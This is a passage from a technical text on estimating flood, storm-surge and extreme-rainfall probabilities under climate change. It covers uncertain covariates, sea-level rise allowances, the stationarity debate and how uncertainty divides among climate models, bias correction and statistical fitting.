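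| What is uncertain | Variance of the shift | Average probability | 5–95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warming only | 64 | 1.08 | 0.52 to 1.93 |
| Slope only | 100 | 1.13 | 0.44 to 2.28 |
| Both | 180 | 1.32 | 0.40 to 3.4 |

A flood with a 1 percent chance at the centre of the record has a 2.7 percent chance after the central projected warming of 2 degrees. Averaging over the uncertainty in the warming raises that only to 2.9 percent, but the 5–95 percent range of the probability runs from 1.4 to 5.1 percent. On this river, an engineer who needs only a single probability can therefore use the central warming with little error, but the result does not show how wrong that probability could be.

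The average probability rises quickly above the central one as the covariate becomes less certain, because the increase depends on the square of $bs/\sigma$. If the standard deviation of the warming were 1.6 degrees instead of 0.8, the average would be 38 percent above the central value. At 2.4 degrees, it would be about double the central value.

The combined range is lopsided because it comes from multiplying two uncertain numbers. *The Perfect Marriage and Much More* (2016) notes that the product of two normal variables is skewed and has heavier tails than a normal distribution, and becomes close to normal only when at least one of them is large compared with its error. Here the slope is only twice its standard error. Gaunt's formulas imply that with worse estimates, the expected number of floods above any level can become infinite. This happens if $s \times s_b$ reaches the scale of the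 Gumbel distribution (here it is 4, against a scale of 20). The true chance of a flood stays finite because a probability cannot exceed one. The infinity arises because normal distributions give a small probability to absurdly steep slopes combined with absurd amounts of warming, and an analyst who gets this result should put limits on both.

Floods also vary from year to year. A Gumbel distribution with a scale of 20 has a variance of about 658, more than three times the 180 from the uncertain shift. A better projection or a better estimate of the slope would therefore do little to improve a forecast of the largest flood in one particular year. The shift matters much more when setting a design level, because an error in it affects every year of the structure's life.

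### Hunter's allowance for sea-level rise

Hunter used the same mathematics to decide how much higher to build on the coast. Suppose the expected number of floods above a height $z$ in some period is $\exp[(\mu - z)/\sigma]$, and the sea will rise by an uncertain amount with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. If the rise follows a normal distribution, it multiplies the expected number of floods by

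$$\exp\left(\frac{m}{\sigma} + \frac{s^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Raising the sea wall by $A$ multiplies the number by $e^{-A/\sigma}$. The two effects cancel when

$$A = m + \frac{s^2}{2\sigma}$$

A wall raised by this allowance should flood as often, on average, as the original wall would have without sea-level rise. The formula doesn't include the wall's height, so the planner doesn't need to choose a return period first.

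For 1990–2100 Hunter took a mean rise of 0.542 metres with a standard deviation of 0.168 metres. The allowance averaged 0.686 metres over 198 tide-gauge records, 26 percent more than the mean rise. It varied from place to place because the scale did. In Australia, the scale is about 0.12 metres at Fremantle, which gives an allowance of 0.66 metres, and about 0.06 metres at Sydney, which gives 0.78 metres. Sydney needs more because its extremes vary less. A wall there that is slightly too low will flood very often, so the possibility of a large rise adds a lot to the average number of floods.

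Hunter matched the expected number of floods rather than the chance of at least one. Suppose two futures are equally likely, and the chance of any flood over a building's life is 10 percent in one and 90 percent in the other. The overall chance is 50 percent. If the flood rate were known, that chance would imply an average of 0.69 floods, but the average across these two futures is 1.20 because there would often be several floods in the worse one. A planner who considered only the chance of at least one flood would therefore miss much of the damage.

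For sea level, analysts usually assume a slope of one, so that each centimetre of rise in mean sea level adds a centimetre to every extreme. Then $s_b$ is zero and the variance of the shift is $s^2$. Nearly all the uncertainty about the shift comes from the projection, which makes the coast the clearest case of a dominant covariate. But the slope may not be exactly one. At Esbjerg, Thejll and colleagues found that the tides and storm surges themselves changed with mean sea level.

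The accuracy of the allowance also depends on the accuracy of $s$. Thejll and colleagues projected a rise of 59 to 97 centimetres at Esbjerg by the end of the century (5th to 95th percentile) under the high-emissions scenario RCP8.5, excluding accelerated melting of land ice. An earlier estimate they cite ranged from 38 to 171 centimetres, which is 3.5 times as wide. Because the formula uses $s^2$, the wider range would make the extra part of the allowance about twelve times as large if both projections were normally distributed. Hunter used the full spread of the climate models for $s$, without dividing it by the square root of the number of models as one would for independent measurements, because the models share code and probably some errors.

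The allowance also depends on the shape of the distribution. A normal distribution has no upper limit, but there is a limit to how fast ice sheets can melt. In a second projection, Hunter assumed a rise between 0 and 2 metres, centred on 1 metre, and the average allowance was 1.44 metres. A normal distribution with the same standard deviation would have given 1.67 metres.

In *Tail behaviour of the statistical distribution of extreme storm surges*, Howard (2022) examined whether the allowance still holds when the shape is not zero, as is generally the case around the British coast. A nonzero shape changes the allowance for British sites in 2100 by less than 5 centimetres and less than 6 percent. Howard therefore accepts the Gumbel distribution for the allowance, but not for estimating the height of unprecedented surges, where the shape has a large effect. The Met Office's *Hunter-style Sea-Level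 Rise Allowances* begin in 2040 because natural short-term variations may matter more before then.

### Why the shape changes the effect of a shift

When the shape is not zero, the allowance depends on the return period. With a general GEV distribution, a small rise $d$ in the location increases the probability of the $T$-year event by a fraction of about

$$\frac{d}{\sigma}\, T^{-\xi}$$

For a Gumbel distribution, $\xi$ is zero and the increase does not depend on the return period. At the 1,000-year level, the increase is half as large as in the Gumbel case when $\xi$ is 0.1, and twice as large when $\xi$ is −0.1. An error in the projected covariate therefore has a smaller percentage effect further into a heavy tail, and a larger one further into a tail with an upper limit. Since $\xi$ is often positive for rainfall and negative for temperature, the same relative error in the shift affects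 a forecast of extreme heat more than one of extreme rain.

When the shape is negative, inserting the central projection can give a probability of zero for an event that has a positive probability once the uncertainty in the projection is averaged in. Let the scale be 20 again and the shape −0.25, so that the upper limit is 80 above the location. At the central projection, a level 5 units above that limit has zero probability of being exceeded. But if the shift is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 8, there is a 27 percent chance that the true limit is higher than that level. Averaging over all values of the shift gives the event a probability of about 1 in 28,000 a year, which may be too small to matter for a storm drain but could matter for a dam or a nuclear plant. Because a normally distributed shift has no largest value, no level is strictly impossible. If the shift does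 have a largest possible value, that value sets an upper limit on the predictive distribution.

### When the scale or the shape depends on the covariate

A covariate that changes the scale affects rarer events more. The 100-year level of a Gumbel distribution is 4.6 times the scale above the location, and the 1,000-year level is 6.9 times the scale above it. Suppose that on the smaller river each degree of warming also adds 5 percent, or 1 unit, to the scale. The 100-year flood then rises by 14.6 per degree instead of 10, and the 1,000-year flood by 16.9. An error of 0.8 degrees in the warming then causes an error of 11.7 in the 100-year flood and 13.5 in the 1,000-year flood. If only the location changed, the error would be 8 in both.

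Averaging over an uncertain scale also raises the probability of exceeding a high level, and the proportional increase grows with the level. If the scale is equally likely to be 18 or 22, the average chance of exceeding a level 100 above the location is 7 percent higher than with a scale of 20. For a level 200 above the location, it is 41 percent higher, and most of that probability comes from the larger scale.

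An uncertain shape has the strongest effect. Suppose the shape of a generalized Pareto distribution has a 90 percent chance of being 0.1 and a 10 percent chance of being 0.5. The table compares an event's probability under the average shape, 0.14, with the average of its probabilities under the two possible shapes. It gives the event's distance beyond the threshold in multiples of the scale.

| Distance beyond the threshold | Average shape inserted | Probabilities averaged | Share from the shape of 0.5 |
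|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3% | 2.4% | 34% |
| 10 | 0.19% | 0.37% | 76% |
| 20 | 0.007% | 0.084% | 98% |

The two methods nearly agree at a distance of 5 but differ by a factor of twelve at 20, where almost the whole answer depends on a possibility to which the analyst gave 10 percent. Farther out, the mixture behaves like its heaviest-tailed component, however small that component's weight. Taleb (2016), in *Stochastic Tail Exponent For Asymmetric Power Laws*, shows the same for an uncertain tail exponent (one divided by the shape) and notes that the convergence can be very slow. A record may therefore contain no evidence of the component that controls the far tail.

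If the shape parameter depends on the covariate, the heaviest tail in the forecast mixture belongs to one of the possible futures. A normal error in the projected warming becomes a normal error in the shape, and the warmest futures determine the probability of the largest events, even if those futures are unlikely. Climate studies mostly avoid this by holding the shape constant, as do Pacifici and colleagues for losses. In these studies, the mixture of heavier and lighter tails comes from parameter uncertainty instead. A small ensemble can have a similar effect, even without a heavy-tailed distribution. Kossin and colleagues warn that one outlying climate model can fatten the tail of their combined distribution, and that with so few models it is hard to know whether the outlier reflects real physics.

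Average losses are more sensitive than probabilities to uncertainty in the shape. The mean excess of a generalized Pareto distribution is $\sigma'/(1-\xi)$, which grows at an increasing rate as the shape $\xi$ approaches one. With a shape of 0.5, the mean is twice the scale $\sigma'$. If the shape is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, the average shape is still 0.5, but the mean is more than three times the scale. Taleb proves that this kind of uncertainty always raises the mean of a one-sided power law, as long as the mean stays finite. According to *On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions* (2014), even slight uncertainty about the exponent also raises the share of the total that comes from the very largest events.

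If the shape parameter is one or more, the mean is infinite, so any nonzero probability of such a shape makes the overall mean infinite. An analyst can introduce that probability by accident. For example, a shape estimated at 0.2, with a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.2, has about 3 chances in 100,000 of exceeding one. The model's probability of exceeding any given loss is still usable, but its expected loss is infinite.

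Real losses cannot be infinite. Chen and Shneer (2024), in *Risk aggregation and stochastic dominance for a class of heavy-tailed distributions*, acknowledge this but defend infinite-mean models because they often fit very heavy-tailed data better than the alternatives. Capping the loss makes the mean finite but not stable. Taleb considers deaths in wars, which are capped by the size of the population and have an exponent of around one half, equivalent to a shape of 2. Their mean is extremely sensitive to the exponent, and because of errors in the historical record, the true mean is more likely to be above the estimate than below it.

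## Estimating the link and using it beyond the record

The engineer's projected warming is uncertain by about 35 percent. The slope of the link contributes less uncertainty than the warming only if its standard error is below 52 cubic metres per second per degree, and eighty years of floods are too few to estimate it that precisely.

### Why the slope is poorly known

When the covariate moves only the location and floods in different years are independent, the standard error of the slope is approximately

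$$s_b \approx \frac{\sigma}{s_X\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the scale of the floods, $n$ is the number of years, and $s_X$ is the standard deviation of the covariate over those years. For the engineer's river, $\sigma$ is 300, so if global temperature had a standard deviation of 0.3 degrees over the eighty years, the standard error is about 110. With an estimated slope of 150, the 95 percent interval runs from about −70 to 370, so the engineer can't rule out that floods shrink as the climate warms. By the variance formula in the previous section, the slope then contributes more than four times as much uncertainty to the 2070 location as the projected warming does.

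The standard error is large partly because floods vary by hundreds of cubic metres per second from year to year, and partly because the temperature has changed by only about a degree. If the covariate stays in the same range, the standard error shrinks slowly, with the square root of the number of years. It shrinks faster if warming continues, because $s_X$ then grows too. Under steady warming, doubling the length of the record divides the standard error by 2.8.

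The formula understates the standard error for rivers where wet years tend to follow wet years. If the correlation between one year's flood and the next is 0.2 and fades over longer gaps, the standard error rises by about a fifth, to 135.

### How the error grows outside the record

The engineer knows the location best at the centre of the record, where warming was 0.6 degrees. At any other warming $X$, its standard error is roughly

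$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}\sqrt{1+\left(\frac{X-\bar{X}}{s_X}\right)^2}$$

where $\bar{X}$ is the average warming over the record. The table applies this to the engineer's river.

| Warming (degrees) | Distance from centre, in standard deviations | Standard error of the location |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (centre of the record) | 0 | 34 |
| 1.2 (today) | 2 | 75 |
| 2.5 (average projection for 2070) | 6.3 | 215 |
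| 3.6 (highest projection for 2070) | 10 | 340 |

These figures assume that the relationship is a straight line. Suppose it is an exponential curve with the same value and slope as the line at the centre of the record. At today's warming the two differ by 5 cubic metres per second, too little to detect in eighty floods with a scale of 300. At 2.5 degrees they differ by 50, and at 3.6 degrees by 130. Uncertainty about the slope is the bigger problem on this river, but the engineer can calculate the slope's standard error, whereas an interval calculated from the straight-line model doesn't account for a possible curve.

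### Thirteen models of storm surge at Norfolk

The engineer also has to decide which covariate to use. Wong (2018), in *An integration and assessment of multiple covariates of nonstationary storm surge*, studied how much this choice matters at Norfolk, Virginia, using hourly sea levels from 1928 to 2013. Wong subtracted a moving one-year average so that the slow rise in mean sea level would not count as surge, then kept daily maxima above the 99th percentile and counted peaks less than about three days apart as one event. Wong modeled the heights of these events with a generalized Pareto distribution and how often they happened with a separate rate.

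Wong tried four model structures. The simplest was stationary. The others let the rate, the rate and scale, or the rate, scale and shape vary with a covariate. The candidate covariates were the calendar year, global temperature, global mean sea level and the winter average of the North Atlantic Oscillation index. The stationary model uses no covariate, so there were 13 models in all.

Wong combined the models by Bayesian model averaging instead of picking one. This method weights each model's estimate by the model's probability given the data, then averages the estimates. Extra parameters lower a model's weight unless they improve the fit enough to compensate. With one covariate at a time, the stationary model received about 55 percent of the weight and the three non-stationary structures about 25, 15 and 5 percent, in order of increasing complexity. These weights hardly changed from one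 covariate to another.

When all 13 models were compared, the stationary model received 23 percent of the weight. Each model started with an equal weight, so the data tripled the stationary model's share and reduced the combined share of the twelve non-stationary models from 92 percent to 77 percent. This is mild evidence for stationarity, although Wong stresses the 77 percent that went to non-stationary models. The data provided almost no basis for choosing a covariate, since the models using time received 21 percent of the weight and those using each of the other three received about 19 percent.

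The choice of covariate did, however, make a clear difference to future estimates. The stationary model gave a 100-year surge of 2.13 metres. Averaging the four model structures raised the median for 2065 by 4 centimetres with the North Atlantic Oscillation as the covariate, 8 with time, 16 with temperature and 23 with sea level. Combining all 13 models gave 2.36 metres, with a 5–95 percent range of 2.14 to 3.07 metres.

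Using temperature or sea level also widened the range compared with the stationary model, while using time or the North Atlantic Oscillation narrowed it. Wong suggests the likely reason is that projected temperature and sea level change more. Wong had rescaled every covariate to run from 0 to 1 over the record. If a covariate moves far outside that interval by 2065, the forecast multiplies any error in its slope by a large distance, as in the example of the engineer's river.

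That explains the widening better than the narrowing. The narrowing may arise because Wong's formula averages the models' return levels, so errors in different models can partly cancel. The published figures are consistent with this. Half of the stationary model's estimates are below 2.13 metres, and it has 23 percent of the weight. If the combined distribution had mixed the models' estimates in proportion to their weights, at least 11 percent of it would be below 2.13 metres, yet its 5th percentile is 2.14. A mixture would have given a wider range because it would have included disagreement between the models as uncertainty.

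For every covariate, the models that let the shape parameter vary gave the widest range. These models received little weight, but they probably account for much of the extreme upper end of the combined forecast at long return periods. The 1,000-year surge has a median of 3.3 metres and a 97.5th percentile of 16 metres.

None of these ranges includes uncertainty about the future covariates. Wong used one climate model run for temperature and one simulation of sea level, both under the high-emissions scenario RCP8.5. The North Atlantic Oscillation projection came from a different climate model under an older scenario. The gap between 4 and 23 centimetres therefore partly reflects different assumptions about emissions. Wong acknowledges that the temperature and sea level projections have sizable uncertainties that the study leaves out.

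### Testing forecasts on the second half of a record

A link can fit a record closely and still forecast badly. To find out how often this happens, Luke and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting nonstationary flood frequencies*, split each of 1,250 series of annual floods in the United States in half. They fitted a log-Pearson type III distribution to the first half, with and without a trend, and tested three forecasts against the second half. The stationary forecast used a single distribution throughout. The second forecast extended the trend in the parameters across the second half. The third, which they call updated stationarity, held the parameters at the values the trend had reached by the end of the first half.

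Overall, the stationary forecasts did best, and extending the trend was rarely the best choice. Updated stationarity was much better than either alternative where physical changes to the river basin, such as those caused by human activity, had affected floods in the first half. Luke and colleagues recommend it for estimating current flood risk in such basins. The trends' covariate was the calendar date, which doesn't need to be projected, so the poor results from extending them came from errors in the fitted trends or from the trends' failure to continue.

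Extending a trend can give a worse forecast than not extending it, even when the trend is real and continues. Suppose the engineer splits the eighty-year record in half, and the location rises steadily throughout. Let $D$ be the true difference in average location between the two halves. The table shows the bias of each forecast of the second-half average and how much variance the slope error adds.

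| Forecast | Average error | Variance from the slope error |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary | $D$ too low | none |
| Updated stationarity | $D/2$ too low | $3\sigma^2/40$ |
| Extended trend | none | $12\sigma^2/40$ |

The mean squared error is the square of the average error plus the variance. By that measure, the stationary forecast is best if $D$ is less than about 0.3 of the scale, extending the trend is best if $D$ is more than about 0.95 of it, and updated stationarity is best in between. On the engineer's river, the two halves of the record differ by about half a degree of warming, which moves the location by 75, or a quarter of the scale. The stationary forecast should therefore have the lowest mean squared error, even though floods on this river are growing.

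The balance is different for 2070, because the expected shift from the centre of the record is 285 and the engineer can use all eighty years. If the true slope is 150, a forecast that ignores the trend has a typical (root-mean-square) error of about 300 in the location, including the effect of uncertain warming. Extending the link to 2070 reduces this to about 230. Holding the location at its estimated present value also gives about 230, but that forecast is too low by 195 on average, so a bridge designed with it would probably flood more often than intended. A stationary model's success in past decades, when the climate had warmed less, is therefore weak evidence that it will work for 2070.

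Anzolin, de Oliveira and colleagues (2024), in *Nonstationary frequency analysis of extreme precipitation*, applied a similar test to rainfall in southern Brazil. At 358 gauges with at least forty years of data, they fitted GEV distributions to the first thirty annual maxima and kept the rest for testing. They conclude that a statistically significant trend is not enough to justify a non-stationary model. The data must also determine the location parameter well; otherwise, the stationary model has more support.

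### Whether a simpler model is safer

Serinaldi and Kilsby's *Stationarity is undead* (2015) makes the best-known argument for keeping the stationary model. It reworks three published flood analyses (Little Sugar Creek in North Carolina, the Red River of the North, and Assunpink Creek in New Jersey) and adds confidence intervals to the estimates. A non-stationary model has more parameters to estimate, and the analyst must also choose which parameters vary and how. Once both sources of error are counted, the more complex models might be no more accurate or credible than the simple ones. A wrong choice of structure could also easily lead to physically inconsistent results.

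Serinaldi and Kilsby accept non-stationary models in some cases. They point out that such a model assumes its pattern of change will hold for the whole life of the structure, which an analyst has reason to believe only if they can identify a well-defined mechanism behind the change. An analyst who found the pattern only by searching the record should keep a stationary model, with intervals wide enough to allow for runs of wet or dry years.

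Such runs can look like trends. Serinaldi, Kilsby and Lombardo (2018), in *Untenable nonstationarity*, examined 250 American rivers largely undisturbed by people. Tests for trends usually use one value a year, which is too little data to measure correlation between years reliably. When the researchers instead reproduced the annual values from daily flows, which give a better estimate of the correlation, the test results changed greatly.

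Milly, Betancourt and colleagues declared stationarity dead in 2008 and answered their critics in *On Critiques of "Stationarity is Dead"* (2015). They agree that extra parameters make estimates more variable, but ask whether planners should ignore the uncertainty from climate change just because it is hard to quantify. On the engineer's river, dropping the slope would cut the reported standard error of the location from 215 to 34, but raise the typical error for 2070 from about 230 to 300. The simpler model looks more precise because the engineer has assumed that the slope is zero, so the standard error leaves out any uncertainty about the slope.

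Milly and colleagues also warn about failing to detect trends that exist. If the true slope on the engineer's river were 150, with a standard error of 110, a standard significance test would miss the trend nearly three times out of four. The lack of a significant trend is therefore poor evidence that floods are not changing, especially when there is a physical reason to expect change.

Some defenders of the stationary model accept that it should come with wider uncertainty to allow for climate change. Milly and colleagues argue that such a model is no longer stationary, because its distribution is wider for the future than for the past. Both sides think that the flood record of a single river is not enough to identify how floods will change, and Milly and colleagues say that they have not found a suitable successor to stationarity. The two sides disagree mainly about what an engineer should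 do until someone finds one. For a bridge meant to last until 2070, the stationary model needs at least the wider intervals that its defenders recommend.

### When global temperature stands in for El Niño

Even a precisely estimated slope can be misleading. Global temperature rises with greenhouse gases, but it also moves with natural swings such as El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. If a swing raises global temperature slightly and local extremes a lot, the fitted slope will be steep. The engineer would then apply that slope to greenhouse warming, which may affect local extremes differently.

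Sherman, Huybers and Tziperman (2023), in *On the attribution of weather events to climate change*, looked for this effect in an 1,800-year climate simulation that had no human influence, because greenhouse gases and other outside drivers were fixed at their 1850 levels. They cut the simulation into 18 segments, each about as long as the observed record. For heat in Australia and Siberia, they fitted GEV distributions whose location depended on global temperature. For drought in Madagascar, they fitted generalized Pareto distributions whose threshold and scale depended on global temperature. They smoothed the temperature over four years, as Philip and colleagues do.

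For hot weeks in south-eastern Australia, the median slope was 4.9 degrees per degree of global temperature, and nearly all the segments gave large positive slopes. For the hottest June days in Siberia, the slopes ranged from about 1 to 4. For drought in Madagascar, they varied widely around zero. Smoothing over four years evidently had not removed the natural swings.

The effect should be weaker in a warming world because the greenhouse trend accounts for more of the change in global temperature. In 35 simulations with historical emissions, the median slope for Australia was 0.4. Sherman and colleagues found a slope of about 2 in the observations and suspect that internal variability raised it.

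An example shows how large the bias could be. Suppose the greenhouse trend accounts for 90% of the variance in smoothed global temperature and internal variability for 10%. If local extremes rise by 1 degree per degree of greenhouse warming but by 4.9 degrees per degree of internal warming, the fitted slope will be about 1.4. After another 2 degrees of greenhouse warming, the forecast would be about 0.8 degrees too hot. Adding years from the same climate would not remove this bias, and the slope's standard error does not include it.

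One remedy is to add an index of El Niño as a second covariate, but this requires estimating another slope from the same short record. Another is to replace global temperature with carbon dioxide concentration, which El Niño affects only slightly compared with the long-term rise. Sherman and colleagues note, however, that warming lags behind the concentration. A third is to separate the underlying response to emissions from natural fluctuations before fitting the link, as Robin and colleagues do when they treat the covariate's path as unknown.

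### Information from other rivers and from physics

An engineer whose record is too short can use the records of other rivers. If twenty similar rivers had the same slope and independent floods, pooling them would cut the standard error from 110 to about 25. But a large storm often floods neighbouring rivers in the same year. If their annual floods have a correlation of 0.3, pooling twenty rivers reduces the standard error only to 64. Adding more rivers with the same correlation could never bring it below 60, still above the 52 the engineer needs.

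The rivers may not share a slope either, since warming can affect snowmelt floods differently from rain floods. A less drastic approach uses the other sites to judge which values are plausible, without forcing every site to be the same. Wong did this at Norfolk, using estimates from 28 tide gauges, including Norfolk's own, to set the prior distribution for each parameter. Pooling also has limits when the model is complex. Wong cites earlier work suggesting that even an index built from six tide gauges probably could not identify a model in which the rate, scale and shape all depend on global temperature.

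Physical knowledge can help more because it does not depend on how much the climate has varied during the record. On the coast, analysts can usually set the slope between mean and extreme sea level to one without estimating it. For rivers, Milly and colleagues suggest combining climate theory, models, flood data and expert opinion. Suppose the engineer's record gives a slope of 150 with a standard error of 110, and these outside sources give an independent estimate of 120 with a standard error of 50. Weighting each estimate by the inverse of its variance gives a slope of 125, with a standard error of about 45.

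The slope's uncertainty would then be about 36 percent, almost the same as that of the projected warming. To get there, the engineer needed an outside estimate more than twice as precise as the one from eighty years of floods. The comparison is this simple only if the outside estimate did not come from the climate models that supplied the projected warming.

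## Which source of uncertainty is largest in practice

Even if physics and other rivers' records made the slope as certain as the projected warming, the engineer would still have to estimate the tail. In *Uncertainties and their interaction in flood hazard assessment with climate change*, Meresa, Murphy and colleagues (2021) found that climate models were the largest source of uncertainty on only two of four Irish rivers, although hydrologists have often assumed that climate projections contribute the most uncertainty to a flood forecast. Studies in other places also disagree about which source is largest, partly because they measured different things.

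### Two ways to measure the shares

The simpler method varies one source at a time. The analyst fixes every choice in the calculation, then switches between climate models while leaving everything else alone, and records how much the flood estimate moves. The analyst then does the same for each of the other sources. The weakness is that the result can depend on the choices that stayed fixed. Suppose two climate models and two distributions give these increases in the 100-year flood, in percent:

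| | Log-normal | GEV | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate model A | 10 | 14 | 12 |
| Climate model B | 20 | 44 | 32 |
| Average | 15 | 29 | 22 |

Whether the choice of climate model or the choice of distribution matters more depends on the starting point. If we start with model A and the log-normal distribution, changing the climate model moves the forecast by 10 points and changing the distribution moves it by 4. If we start with model B and the log-normal, changing the climate model still moves it by 10 points, but changing the distribution moves it by 24.

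Analysis of variance uses all four results. The averages for the climate models lie 10 points either side of the overall mean of 22, which gives a variance of 100. The averages for the distributions lie 7 points either side, which gives 49. If the two effects added up, model B with the GEV would give 22 + 10 + 7 = 39, but it gives 44. Each of the four results is 5 points away from its additive prediction, which contributes another 25. This is the interaction term, which arises because the effect of one choice depends on the other. Climate models account for 57 percent of the total variance of 174, distributions for 28 percent and the interaction for 14 percent.

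An interaction comes from both sources together. Some analysts report it separately, while others count it in full toward each source, so the shares add up to more than 100 percent. The variance of the engineer's shift also includes an interaction, the joint term that comes from being wrong about both the slope and the warming.

Under either method, the shares depend on which options the analyst includes. Adding an unusual bias-correction method raises the share for bias correction, and a source with only one option gets a share of zero, however uncertain it really is.

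### Four Irish rivers

Meresa and colleagues used simulation, combining 12 climate models under a single high-emissions scenario with five methods of bias correction. Their hydrological model has four adjustable parameters, so they drew 30,000 random sets of values and kept 300 that reproduced past flows well. They then fitted three distributions (log-normal, log-logistic and GEV) to the annual maximum flows. The combinations give 54,000 estimates of each flood.

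The table shows the results for the 100-year flood. The analysis of variance covers the change in that flood between 1976–2005 and 2070–2099.

| River | Largest source, one at a time | Largest source, analysis of variance | Second-largest, analysis of variance | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwater | Climate models | Climate models (36.5%) | Distribution | 16% |
| Slaney | Distribution | Climate models | Bias correction | 16.8% |
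| Newport | Climate models | Distribution (36.3%) | Climate models | 25.2% |
| Boyne | Bias correction | Bias correction (30%) | Distribution (25.5%) | 22% |

On the Boyne, climate models were the third-largest source of uncertainty, at 22.5 percent. The hydrological parameters were the smallest source on every river, typically about 5 percent, with a maximum of 9 percent on the Boyne. Meresa and colleagues acknowledge that keeping only 300 parameter sets may have made this share small, and they did not try a second hydrological model. The published shares for the Boyne add up to 109 percent, so at least one must be wrong.

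The choice of bias correction can matter a great deal. With one method, the projected 50-year flood on the Blackwater rises by more than 90 percent by the middle of the century, while the other methods give smaller increases.

The one-at-a-time comparison and the analysis of variance give conflicting results for the Slaney and the Newport, but the difference in method may not be the only reason. The one-at-a-time comparison used the size of floods, estimated from a fit to all 125 years from 1976 to 2100, whereas the analysis of variance used the change in flood size between two thirty-year periods, estimated from a fit to each.

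The share of uncertainty attributed to climate models probably includes a good deal of sampling error, because each projection supplies only thirty annual maxima per period. If the true shape parameter for the engineer's river is zero, a GEV fitted to thirty annual floods estimates the 100-year flood with a standard error of about 390 cubic metres per second. The estimated percentage change in that flood between two such periods would have a standard error of about 23 percentage points even if the climate did not change. Twelve climate models that simulated the same underlying change would therefore still produce different estimates of it.

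The Irish analysis has no separate share for this parameter uncertainty, so much of it must end up in the share for climate models. Some must also end up in the interactions, because one freak flood affects a GEV fit more than a fit with fewer parameters. Effenberger and Knutti acknowledge a similar problem in their study of wind and solar power. They had one run for each pair of global and regional models, so their shares for the models still include some internal variability, even after averaging over ten years.

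The distribution's share measures how far three fitted formulas disagree but excludes the error in fitting each one. The total statistical uncertainty on these rivers could therefore be well above the 36.3 percent reported for the Newport. Leaving out parameter uncertainty may also explain why the published shares are so similar for the 10-, 50- and 100-year floods.

Meresa and colleagues suspect that each river's characteristics affect the ranking, but four rivers are too few to test the idea. The Newport is small, with forestry and a lake, while drainage works on the Boyne have made it respond faster to rain.

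### Where climate models lead

*Intercomparison of different uncertainty sources in hydrological climate change projections* (Jobst, Kingston and colleagues, 2018) examines the upper Clutha River in New Zealand, where flow depends heavily on snow. According to a summary by Meresa and colleagues, climate models were the largest source of uncertainty, followed by the emissions scenario, bias correction and the hydrological model. Two Norwegian studies had similar results. *Climate change impacts on the seasonality and generation processes of floods* identifies climate projections and downscaling or bias-correction methods as the largest contributors to uncertainty. *Changing flood dynamics in Norway since the last millennium* compares several climate models, two bias-correction methods and two hydrological models, and reports that climate projections contributed the most uncertainty in most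 catchments.

None of these rankings includes the uncertainty from fitting the tail. Lawrence points out in *Uncertainty introduced by flood frequency analysis in the estimation of climate change* (2016) that studies of future floods rarely consider it. In *Uncertainty introduced by flood frequency analysis in projections for changes in flood* (2020), Lawrence included it for 115 Norwegian catchments by fitting three distributions to floods from 500 hydrological simulations. According to Meresa and colleagues, the choice of distribution was then a dominant source of uncertainty, along with the climate models.

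Climate models also contribute the most uncertainty in a study of Belgian rainfall. Hosseinzadehtalaei, Tabari and Willems, in *Precipitation intensity–duration–frequency curves for central Belgium with an ensemble of EURO-CORDEX simulations*, analysed 88 runs of eight regional climate models, which used large-scale weather from ten global models, under two emissions scenarios. They calculated the change in heavy rainfall between 1961–1990 and 2071–2100. For the 10-year event, the rarest they considered, the regional model was generally the largest source of uncertainty, followed by the global model and then the scenario.

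Interactions made up 6 to 65 percent of the total uncertainty in the fine-grid runs, depending on the return period and the duration of the rainfall (1 to 30 days). Hosseinzadehtalaei and colleagues attribute the highest values to internal variability, because chance differences between runs can look like interactions.

Their ranking also depends on how they handled missing runs. Many pairs of global and regional models had not been run together, so they estimated each missing result by adding the average effects of the two models. Without these estimates, the global model became the largest source of uncertainty. The estimates also leave out any interaction between the two models, so using them may have made the interactions look smaller than they are.

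Hosseinzadehtalaei and colleagues used one type of distribution and left out parameter uncertainty. These choices matter less for a 10-year event than for a 100-year one. Their result is therefore good evidence that climate models are the largest source of uncertainty for moderately rare rainfall, but it can't establish whether the same is true for the 100-year event.

### Where the statistical fit leads

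*Uncertainties in Future U.S. Extreme Precipitation from Downscaled Climate Projections* (Lopez-Cantu, Prein and Samaras) compares five public datasets containing a total of 227 downscaled projections. For each projection, it fits one GEV to annual maximum rainfall for the second half of the twentieth century and another for 2044–2099, then divides the future return level by the past one.

Averaged over the country, the 25-year rainfall rose by 11 to 36 percent under RCP4.5, depending on the dataset. Switching to RCP8.5 added only 1 to 8 percentage points. On these averages, the variance between datasets is more than ten times the variance between scenarios. The datasets contain different climate models, but Lopez-Cantu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared results for the one model downscaled in all five, so the downscaling methods are probably the main cause of the differences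 between datasets.

In USGS's *Development of Projected Depth-Duration-Frequency Curves for Precipitation in Florida* (2025), the projected increase in precipitation depth also depends on the choice of dataset. The median increase for 2050–2089 ranges from 1 to 63 percent across six datasets and various regions, durations and return periods. When USGS pooled the datasets, the range was 4 to 23 percent.

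Lopez-Cantu and colleagues found that the choice of dataset was the largest source of uncertainty for the 2-year rainfall, accounting for about 60 percent of the variance in some places. For the 100-year rainfall, the largest source was the GEV fit, which accounted for about 70 percent in some places. The scenario contributed about 20 percent on average at short return periods and almost nothing at long ones.

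These percentages only weakly indicate the size of the parameter uncertainty. The published formula for the GEV's share measures how much the average width of the confidence interval differs between datasets. The share would be zero if all five datasets had equally wide intervals, however wide the intervals were. Lopez-Cantu and colleagues also averaged the projections within each dataset before comparing datasets, which removed most of the disagreement between climate models. The study therefore does not show that parameter uncertainty exceeds climate-model uncertainty.

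At White Oak Bayou, a heavily built-up watershed in Houston, random variation in rainfall adds more uncertainty than the choice of climate model. Hydrologists combined five climate models into 51 possible future climates, used a random weather generator to produce fifty 30-year rainfall records for each, and fitted a GEV distribution to each record. For most events in 2021–2050, records from the same future climate differed 1.5 to 2.5 times as much as the future climates differed from one another. For 2071–2100, the ratio was 2 to 3.

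The hydrologists attribute the variation between records to the natural variability of the local climate, which nobody can reduce. But part of the variation between records is error from fitting a GEV to only thirty maxima, which longer simulations would reduce. They may also have understated the disagreement between climate models, because they kept only the five of their fifteen models that best matched past rainfall extremes and gave more weight to models that agreed with the others.

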